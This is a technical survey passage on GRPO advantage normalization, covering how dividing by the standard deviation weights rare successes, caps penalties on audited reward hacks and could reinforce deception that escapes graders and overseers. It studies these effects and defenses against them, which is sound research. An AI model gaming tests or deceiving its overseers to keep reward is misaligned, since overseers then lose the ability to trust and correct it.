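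Reward hacking can be severe even without standard-deviation normalization. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained language models against a small reward model using Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. They scored the results with a larger model not used in training. In one summarization experiment, the small model's scores kept rising while the larger model's scores collapsed. On a test of general instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate against human-written answers fell from 38% before this training to 27% after it.

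Ono and colleagues trace much of the damage to advantages with the wrong sign, which reinforce bad answers or suppress good ones. Dividing by the standard deviation can't cause these errors, because a positive divisor never changes a sign, but it can change how much weight a group containing them gets. In their Dr. GRPO runs, which skip this division, the share of wrong signs still grew during training.

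### Why a larger penalty stops helping

The failed correction in the arithmetic environment has a simple mathematical explanation. With the sample standard deviation, the squared advantages in a mixed group always add up to $G-1$, and the advantages themselves add up to zero. If a caught hack has the advantage $A_1$, the other $G-1$ advantages add up to $-A_1$, so their squares add up to at least $A_1^2/(G-1)$. Therefore

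$$A_1^2\left(1+\frac{1}{G-1}\right)\le G-1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad A_1 \ge -\frac{G-1}{\sqrt{G}}.$$

A caught hack's advantage can't fall below −2.47 in a group of eight or −3.75 in a group of sixteen, no matter how large the penalty is. As the penalty on a single caught hack grows, the advantage of every other response in the group approaches $+1/\sqrt{G}$.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a group of eight, four hacks and four failures, in which the checks catch one hack. An uncaught hack scores 1.2 and a failure 0.2. The next table extends their example to other penalties.

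| Score given to the caught hack | Its advantage | Each uncaught hack | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, like a failure | −0.72 | 1.21 | −0.72 |
| −0.8 | −1.77 | 1.06 | −0.35 |
| −5.94, the enlarged penalty | −2.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Lower without limit | −2.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Even a very large penalty on the caught hack leaves the three uncaught hacks with positive advantages, exactly equal to what an honest solution in the same group would get. As the penalty grows, the failures also get positive advantages, almost the same as those of the uncaught hacks.

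Increasing the penalty still helps a little, since it lowers the advantage of the uncaught hacks from 1.06 to 0.59, but it can't make up for the groups in which the audit catches nothing. If each rollout has a 28% chance of being checked, all four hacks escape 27% of the time, and each then gets an advantage of 0.94. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the checks, the total hack advantage divided by group size is 0.016, so training very slightly reinforces the hacks in the eight-rollout group. With a full audit, that figure would be −0.468.

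If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the enlarged penalty makes the average update the same as under a full audit. The caught hack's centred advantage is −5.75, compared with 0.5 for each hack when all four escape, so the occasional catch outweighs the misses.

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small penalties. If an audit catches every hack in a group whose other rollouts all failed, scoring the hacks even slightly below the failures reverses the advantages at nearly full strength, so the size of the penalty hardly matters. In the programming environment, one run that scored caught hacks at −0.25 instead of −2.5 also suppressed hacking.

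### Where to apply the penalty

A trainer can lower a suspicious rollout's reward before normalization or scale down its advantage afterwards. Wu and Tang lowered the reward, arguing that the group's mean and standard deviation should already reflect the penalty so that normalization doesn't undo it. They detected likely hacks by scoring the model's internal activations in each rollout against a "shortcut" direction, which they had obtained by comparing sentences about gaming a measure with sentences about doing the work. They then reduced the reward of rollouts that scored above their group's average.

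*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that discounting a suspicious rollout's advantage after normalization does not correct that rollout's effect on the rest of its group. Suppose the suspicious rollout has the only positive reward in a group of sixteen, and the trainer cuts its advantage to a tenth. Its advantage falls from 3.87 to 0.39, but the other fifteen rollouts each keep the −0.26 they would have received if the success were genuine.

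Using the reduced weight when computing the mean and standard deviation corrects this only partly. The other advantages shrink to −0.08, but the suspicious rollout still gets 1.22, about a third of its original advantage instead of a tenth, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the remaining difference. With weighted centring alone, its advantage would fall to about a tenth. Tian and colleagues avoid the problem with a different normalization that limits a rollout's advantage to its reliability weight.

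Applying the penalty before normalization also has a serious weakness, which follows from the analysis by Li and colleagues. If all the passes in a group are hacks that score 3.5 and the failures score 0.5, cutting every hack's score to 1.0 leaves the advantages unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. The penalty works in such a group only if it makes the hacks score less than the failures.

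This may explain why the strength of the penalty made such a difference to Wu and Tang. In their more successful version, the reward r of a rollout with an above-average shortcut score z became

$$r' = r\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z}}\right).$$

The penalty removes between α/2 and α of a hack's reward. With α = 1, a hack keeps up to half its reward and often still scores higher than a failed attempt. With α = 2, its reward becomes negative. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 99.9% without a penalty, 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2. Raising α further reduced the rate only slightly.

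The remaining hacks may occur because shortcuts are scored relative to the group average. If every rollout in a group hacks, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward. The experiments varied the form and strength of the penalty but not whether it came before or after normalization, so the claim that it has to come before is supported only by argument.

Li and colleagues tested a correction devised by Sakib and colleagues that suggests a more precise rule. The correction computes a group's advantages twice, once from the original rewards and once from the penalized ones. If the group is audited, it adds the difference between the two sets, divided by the probability of an audit. The penalty therefore enters before normalization, while the compensation for unaudited groups enters afterwards, where the cap can't reduce it. In the arithmetic environment, the correction reduced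 hacking to between 0.4% and 2.2% in three runs, but the policies solved 8 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than with the low-pass rule. Li and colleagues attribute that loss to the correction's noise and the way it allocates audits.

### From gaming tests to strategic deception

Strategic deception means that a policy misleads its overseers to achieve something, such as continued reward or freedom from correction. A deceptive shortcut, as defined earlier, does not have to serve such a purpose.

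Some of the argument also applies to strategic deception, because the advantage formula contains only rewards. A deceptive rollout that fools the grader gets the same advantage as an honest success. It gets the largest weight when the honest attempts in its group fail, and the cap limits its punishment when an overseer catches it. Training also selects for deception that escapes detection, because an uncaught rollout always gets a higher advantage than a caught one, with or without division by the standard deviation.

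Normalization can amplify a behaviour only if the policy samples it, and this premise is much less certain. The studies of test-gaming began with hacks that were common or became common within a few dozen steps, but planned deception might be far rarer. Wu and Tang's runs generated about 51,000 rollouts each, so a behaviour that the policy produced once in 100,000 attempts would have had only a 40% chance of appearing in a given run.

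Deception also has to earn a reward, and whether it does depends on the grader. A language model that reads an answer can credit it with things it doesn't contain, while a program that runs tests has no beliefs to manipulate. Tian and colleagues used one language model as the grader while training a model to answer medical questions, and a different one as an independent judge. After ordinary GRPO, 25% of all positive criteria received credit from the training grader but not from the independent judge, compared with 22% after training with their method. Ordinary disagreement between the two graders could account for part of both figures, and neither figure shows whether an answer was meant to deceive.

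Deception that earns reward does not necessarily get a large weight. A policy might do the task properly during training while concealing that it would behave differently elsewhere. Its rollouts would earn the same reward as honest ones, often in groups where most rollouts succeed. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to successes that are rare within their group, so it would not give these rollouts extra weight just because the deception is rare.

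It is also uncertain what the update would reinforce. Every token of a rewarded rollout gets the same advantage, so deceptive reasoning before a successful answer becomes more likely along with the answer. But rollouts that succeed without that reasoning get the same advantage, so on average the reward favors deception only if it makes success more likely than the alternatives do.

Wu and Tang measured deception during training in a limited way. Besides the shortcut direction, they derived a deception direction from pairs of sentences, such as one about hiding intentions and one about being open. As hacking became dominant, the average score on the deception direction rose modestly, but the scores of hacks and other rollouts overlapped heavily. The shortcut direction separated the two far better, scoring a random hack above a random rollout of another kind 97% of the time. They infer that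 the models represented hacking mainly as an opportunistic shortcut.

That reading is plausible for test-gaming, but a weak signal on this direction doesn't rule out deception. The direction reflects explicit statements of intent in everyday sentences, and a model could mislead a grader without activating that direction. A program also did the grading in this environment, so there was little to deceive.

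The available evidence doesn't connect dividing by the standard deviation to strategic deception. The ablations in the arithmetic environment and the image experiments vary the division but measure test-gaming and image quality. The measurements of the deception direction all come from runs that kept the division. A direct test would train the same policy with and without the division, match the learning rates, leave out the audits, and use a grader that the policy can mislead. If rare deceptive successes behave like other rare successes, the difference between the two runs should grow with the group size.

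## What the division is good for and what can replace it

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight, even when they come from luck, so a developer might leave the division out. The main theoretical defence of it is that it allows longer training steps on prompts where they are safe.

### A step size for each prompt

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard optimization rule that the more sharply a function curves, the shorter the step gradient ascent can safely take, because the slope changes faster along the way. If the curvature never exceeds L, a step size of 1/L is safe.

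They apply this rule to the success rate $p_i$ on prompt i, as a function of the parameters. Their policy is a simplified one in which each answer's score is linear in the parameters and each prompt has exactly one correct answer. If X bounds the size of the features that describe the answers, the slope and the curvature satisfy

$$\lVert\nabla p_i\rVert \le 2X\sigma_i^2, \qquad \lVert\nabla^2 p_i\rVert \le 4X^2\sigma_i^2, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i).$$

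When the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds, $\sigma_i$ is small and the success rate is nearly flat, so a long step does little harm.

The variance changes during a step, so these bounds alone don't justify dividing by it. Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature stays below $\tfrac{5}{2}X^2\sigma_i$ within a distance of $\sigma_i/X$ from the starting point, which suggests a step size proportional to $1/\sigma_i$. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the step's length to $2\eta X\sigma_i$. At their learning rate of $\eta = 2/(5X^2)$, that is $0.8\,\sigma_i/X$, so the step stays inside the region where the bound holds. Dividing by the variance would allow steps of up to $2\eta X$ however small $\sigma_i$ was, and those could leave the region.

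They then bound how close training gets to a point where the gradient vanishes. After the same number of steps, the bound with the division equals the bound without it multiplied by

$$C = \tfrac{5}{2}\,\bar\sigma,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over prompts and training steps. The division therefore has the better guarantee whenever $\bar\sigma$ is below 0.4. In two of their training runs, C ended at 0.28 and 0.45.

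A better upper bound doesn't prove that training is faster. The analysis uses exact gradients, so it leaves out silent groups and the noise from a lone success. The theorem also assumes that updates on one prompt don't affect any other, so extra weight on one prompt can't hurt the others. But a rare strategy can take over within a normal run only if prompts share parameters, so the defence is strongest in a setting where the main worry about the division could hardly arise.

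### Tests on mathematics problems

Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on easier and harder parts of GSM8K with groups of eight. They compared the usual division by each group's own standard deviation, division by one standard deviation shared across the batch, and no division. The table gives the final accuracy after 500 steps, averaged over three runs.

| | Easier GSM8K | Harder GSM8K | MATH, level 2 |
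|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| No division | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

All three rules used the learning rate that worked best without the division, so better tuning does not explain GRPO's lead. But part of the lead probably comes from the size of the updates, because the batch version, which gives all prompts in a batch the same factor, recovers 1.6 of the 4.2 points on MATH. The remaining 2.6 points are a better estimate of what the per-prompt factor contributes.

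The lead emerged between steps 100 and 300. Before that, the three rules performed alike, although C was already below 1. Ge and colleagues suggest that the mixed groups had similar success rates then, so the per-prompt factors were nearly equal.

With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, the lead disappeared. Accuracy on the training problems was 85.9% with the division, 85.4% with the batch version and 86.1% with neither. Each figure is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Ge and colleagues point out that with groups of eight, the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of 1.5, that the optimizer compensates for any common rescaling, and that this model could already solve 68% of the problems. In another experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, tested on competition problems, training with the division scored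 about six points higher than training without it, but each rule was run only once.

An earlier abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* claimed that synthetic tasks and GSM8K confirmed a consistent benefit, but the 7-billion-parameter results do not support calling it consistent. The evidence for the premise that a prompt's reward variance tracks its curvature is also modest. The correlation between reward variance and a proxy for curvature at any given point in training averaged 0.34.

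### Rare correct solutions

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that removing the division reduces the weight of questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the ones the model can learn most from. Without the division, it takes about two lone successes to move the policy as far as one does with it, given matched learning rates and groups of sixteen.

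However, dividing by the standard deviation is a poorly targeted way to find rare solutions. It boosts a prompt with fifteen successes in sixteen as much as a prompt with one, although the policy has little left to find on the prompt it nearly always solves. A rule called MaxRL, which *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) includes in its comparison, divides by the group's mean reward instead. A lone success in sixteen then gets an advantage of 15. Its prompt has almost twice the influence of an evenly split prompt, while a prompt with a lone failure has only an eighth of the evenly split prompt's influence.

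MaxRL would also give a false pass an advantage of 15. Either rule is more useful to a developer when more of the rare successes are genuine.

### Changing the denominator

Most replacements keep the centred reward and change only what it is divided by:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{D}.$$

The table below shows the weights that different choices of D give for pass/fail rewards and groups of sixteen. The last column compares the prompt multiplier for a group with one success to that for an evenly split group.

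| Denominator D | Lone success | Success in an even split | Influence of the lone-success prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation (GRPO) | 3.87 | 1.00 | 48% |
| 1 (no division) | 0.94 | 0.50 | 23% |
| Batch standard deviation, here 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.00 | 23% |
| Group standard deviation, but at least 0.35 | 2.68 | 1.00 | 33% |
| Mean absolute deviation | 8.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Group mean (MaxRL) | 15.00 | 1.00 | 188% |

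Removing the division restores the plain success-rate objective, but it also shrinks the updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when a group has only one success, advantages fall by a factor of nearly 3 in groups of eight and up to about 10 in groups of 64 to 128. In an evenly split group, the factor is 2 at any size. A developer who removes the division and keeps the old learning rate therefore slows all learning, especially on hard prompts, though the Adam optimizer offsets much of the slowdown that all prompts share.

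Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation avoids most of that rescaling. *SeeUPO* (2026) shows mathematically that dividing by one constant per batch leaves the optimal policy for that batch unchanged, but dividing by a factor that differs between prompts changes it. The constant still varies from batch to batch. If every group in a batch had one success in sixteen, the batch standard deviation would equal the group's, and each success would again get an advantage of 3.87. With graded rewards, a few prompts with widely spread scores can also shrink the updates for all the others.

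*Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* proposes a compromise for models that process images. The method sorts prompts by the visual complexity of the image and the model's confidence, then uses one standard deviation for all prompts of similar difficulty. The reported average gain of 11.3% across five benchmarks seems to be relative to the model before this training, so we can't tell from it how much sharing the standard deviation helped.

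A floor on the divisor, $D = \max(\sigma, c)$, lets the developer choose how much reweighting to keep. For pass/fail rewards in groups of sixteen, any floor below 0.24 has no effect, and a floor of 0.5 removes the reweighting entirely. A floor is more useful with graded rewards. If seven of eight rollouts score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, a floor of 0.1 cuts the best rollout's advantage from 2.65 to 0.09. The developer has to decide in advance which differences matter, and a small bonus that should influence training will lose weight too. These effects are calculated, and none of the experiments described here tested a floor.

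Replacing the standard deviation with a more robust measure of spread makes the overweighting worse. Statisticians often use the median absolute deviation because a few outliers can't distort it, but with pass/fail rewards the lone success is the outlier. In a group of sixteen with one success, fifteen rewards equal the median of 0, so the median absolute deviation is also 0. With the usual small constant of 0.0001 in the denominator, the success would get an advantage of 9,375. The mean absolute deviation stays above zero in every mixed group, but it equals $2\frac{k}{G}\big(1-\frac{k}{G}\big)$, and dividing by it doubles the weight that GRPO gives a lone success.

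A developer can also keep GRPO's formula and sample larger groups. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per group quadruples the compute needed to generate answers and raises the weight of a lone success from 3.87 to 7.94, but far fewer successes are alone in their group. At a success rate of 5%, the share of mixed groups with exactly one success falls from 66% to 13%. If the policy uses a strategy only once in a thousand rollouts, however, nearly all of that strategy's successes are still alone and now carry about twice the weight.

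Ge and colleagues correct for the division by changing how often each prompt is drawn. Their variant, IS-GRPO (IS for importance sampling), draws prompts with probability proportional to a running estimate of their standard deviation, then divides by the standard deviation as usual. The two factors cancel on average, so training follows the gradient of the average success rate. A lone success still gets an advantage of 3.87, but its prompt is drawn less often. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment on MATH, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, about a point more than the other rules.

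It disadvantages the hardest prompts. Each prompt's estimate starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 10% after every silent group. Ten silent groups in a row reduce the prompt's chance of selection to about a third of its starting value, which saves computation but delays the discovery of a rare solution.

### Fixed signs and silent groups

The simplest replacement ignores the group altogether:

$$A_i = 2r_i - 1.$$

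One replacement gives every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, even in groups where all the responses succeed or all fail. This is the same as subtracting a constant baseline of 0.5 from a 0/1 reward and doubling the result, so the average update is exactly twice the gradient of the success rate, with no difficulty bias. SignBalance also gives every success a fixed weight, but it scales the failures to balance the successes.

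A poorly fitting baseline usually adds noise. At a success rate of 5%, the squared noise is about five times that of the centred advantage, if both are scaled to the same average update and all rollouts have gradients of similar size. In a group with one success and fifteen failures, the success's share of the squared weight also falls from 94% to 6%.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a large gain from this rule in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps and tested it on all 1,319 test questions.

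| Rule | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 28.4% (7 runs) | 81.7% (7 runs) |
| Fixed signs | 73.8% (7 runs) | 85.8% (5 runs) |

The untrained model scored 25.5%. Nie and colleagues call the first rule "DrGRPO" but state that their implementation divides by the group's standard deviation. The 28.4% is therefore the result for the standard GRPO advantage, and the experiment does not include a version that only subtracts the mean.

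They blame gradient starvation, in which silent groups leave the policy too little to learn from. In one logged run with groups of four, 69% of the 800 groups were silent. The trainer used only four groups per step, so if silent groups occurred independently, nearly a quarter of the steps would have had no reward signal.

Starvation could plausibly slow learning, but it doesn't easily explain a gap of 45 points. Nie and colleagues prove that with fixed signs, groups in which every rollout fails raise the success rate on average. However, the centred advantage follows the same gradient on average using only mixed groups. By their calculation, at a success rate of 25% the average update is 2.0 times the gradient with fixed signs and 1.4 times with the standard advantage, which is not a large difference.

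Another of their tests suggests that much of the gap reflects the form of the answers. The model could write up to 512 tokens, and they sampled its answers instead of always taking the most likely token. On 200 GSM8K questions, the untrained model solved 81.4% at the first attempt. Training with the standard rule raised this to 85.3%, and training with fixed signs raised it to 93.2%. The main test looked for the answer after a required marker, and training cut answers off at 256 tokens. The untrained model solved only a quarter of the problems in the main test, probably losing most of its marks for layout or length.

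If so, the all-fail groups held useful information, because their failures shared a fault that the policy could correct by making all of them less likely. Wrong answers to hard mathematics problems have less in common. On MATH-500 with groups of eight, the order reversed: the standard rule averaged 32.3% over three runs and fixed signs averaged 29.3%. Individual fixed-sign runs ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%.

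The recovery at groups of eight doesn't isolate the effect of group size either, because those runs also accumulated gradients over more samples and cut answers off at 192 tokens.

### Other comparisons on language models

Most other comparisons on mathematics with pass/fail rewards find small differences. *DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained three models with groups of eight for 300 steps and averaged their scores over a set of mathematics benchmarks. *GPG* (Chu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH and averaged its scores over five benchmarks.

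| Comparison | Group standard deviation | Batch standard deviation | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Zhou, Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.6 | 39.9 | 39.6 |
| Zhou, Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 49.3 | 48.6 |
| Chu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.3 | not tested | 43.9 |

According to the analysis in *DARO*, the batch version and no division give prompts the same relative weights, yet their averages differ by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The usual division and no division differ by no more than that (0 to 0.9 points), so these runs can't show which is better. The DARO method learns a separate weight for each success count. It had the highest average on all three models (21.4, 40.6 and 50.8), but it also discards silent groups, as DAPO does, and its lead over DAPO was 0.5 to 2.4 points.

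The 1.4-point lead in *GPG* depends on very few questions. On AMC23, a competition benchmark, the scores of 60.0 and 52.5 are consistent with 24 and 21 correct answers out of 40, and that three-question difference accounts for 1.5 points of the average.

Chu and colleagues also offer a different explanation for any benefit from the division. A trainer usually averages the update over all B prompts in the batch, including the M silent ones, which contribute nothing. Multiplying the update by $B/(B-M)$ corrects for this. Without the division, this correction raised the average score from 43.9 to 47.8, a larger gain than the division gave. They suggest that dividing by small standard deviations partly has the same effect. If so, some of the division's apparent benefit comes from larger updates when many prompts are silent, and a developer could get that benefit without changing the balance between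 hard and easy prompts.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K for 80 steps reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without the division, compared with 52.6% in one standard run. The length normalization also differed in those two runs. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model by the French AI company Mistral, similarly found that normalizing by group, by minibatch or not at all made no significant difference to test performance or answer-length growth.

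The differences are clearer on tasks other than mathematics. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, with rewards that are highest on average for honest probabilities. For each of two such rewards, it compares runs that differed only in whether they used the division. In both comparisons, the division left accuracy about the same but made the probabilities steadily worse, and the forecasts became too extreme. Bereket and Leskovec found the same overconfidence in a smaller model and derived it from the formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the division improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average.

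Results conflict for agents that act over many steps. *GAGPO* (2026) reports that removing normalization did more damage than any other change to its method, on both household chores in ALFWorld and a shopping task. It also reports that normalizing across the batch did worse than normalizing within each group. Wang's runs in ALFWorld had the opposite result. *GAGPO* gives each step its own advantage, calculated recursively from later steps, so its updates may depend more on a stable scale. Its ablation may also have removed the centring, not just the division.

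### Why the results disagree

Whether the division helps or harms depends largely on the kind of reward. With a reliable pass/fail check, it distorts little except the balance between prompts. It does harm when a noisy reward model supplies the scores, as Li, Zhang and colleagues found, or when the policy has to forecast chance outcomes. It can help when the developer wants the policy to pursue a small second reward, as in the tool-calling runs of Liu, Dong and colleagues.

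Group size limits what an experiment can detect. Both Ge and colleagues and Zhou, Ma and colleagues used groups of eight, where the division can reweight prompts only slightly. A tie at that size is weak evidence about training with 64 rollouts per prompt, where both the benefit and the harm should be larger.

Some problems that can look like faults of the division come from the group-mean baseline instead. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) study rewards that depend on the other rollouts in the group, such as a bonus for being different from them. The group mean is then no longer a harmless baseline, because each rollout affects the others' rewards. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion questions, using groups of two and no division. The squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49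 as the policy collapsed onto the majority answer. A different baseline, which credits each rollout with its effect on the whole group, reduced the error to 0.08. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference, so no choice of denominator would have helped.

### What developers use

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes the division in its formula, but DeepSeek dropped it in V3.2 at the end of 2025. Mistral chose minibatch normalization for all the experiments in *Magistral*, citing earlier work on the difficulty bias. Gao and colleagues and the faithful-uncertainty team both train without the division by default.

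Readers can't tell which normalization rule a run used from the name of its training library, because TRL and verl, two widely used open-source libraries, both make the division a setting. To reproduce a run, they need to know which rollouts the standard deviation covers, the group size, the constant in the denominator, and how the run treats silent groups.

### Checking lone successes during a run

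Trainers already compute the numbers needed to tell how much these effects matter in a particular run. The most useful is the distribution of the success count k over groups, including k = 0 and k = G. The average success rate is a poor substitute because success rates differ widely between prompts. In the run logged by Nie and colleagues, 55% of groups failed completely and 14.5% succeeded completely, so 69.5% were silent. A calculation from the model's average accuracy of about 25% would have predicted only 32%.

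The next number is the share of the squared advantages that belongs to lone successes. With GRPO's division and pass/fail rewards, it follows directly from the counts:

$$\text{share} = \frac{n_1}{n_{\text{mixed}}}\cdot\frac{G-1}{G},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of groups with exactly one success and $n_{\text{mixed}}$ the number of mixed groups. If 40% of the mixed groups of sixteen have a lone success, those single rollouts hold 37.5% of the squared weight in the batch. For other rules, the trainer can add up the squares of the logged advantages. A rising share means that fewer and fewer rollouts decide the direction of training.

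Somebody then has to read those rollouts or run a stricter verifier on them. If thirty lone successes chosen at random all turn out to be genuine, the share of false ones is probably below 10%. It helps to read the same number of successes from evenly split groups to see whether the verifier is equally unreliable everywhere and needs improving, or fails mainly on lone successes, which makes the division more harmful. Sampling the prompt again can help identify lucky guesses, because they seldom succeed twice. Hacks and real solutions often succeed again, and only reading the rollouts can tell them apart.

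With graded rewards, every rollout may have a different score, so the trainer needs a separate check of correctness to count the correct rollouts, k. It should also log each group's standard deviation before dividing by it. If a group has no correct rollout but its advantages are of normal size, they come mainly from a length penalty or a small bonus. Such groups are worth inspecting. Late in training, so are groups with a single failure, because the verifier may have rejected a correct answer.

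If lone successes are false positives more often than other successes, the trainer can recheck them before each update. Each group has at most one, so even a verifier that needs a lot of compute may be practical. If a group's only success fails the second check and the trainer scores it like the other failures, every advantage in the group becomes zero.
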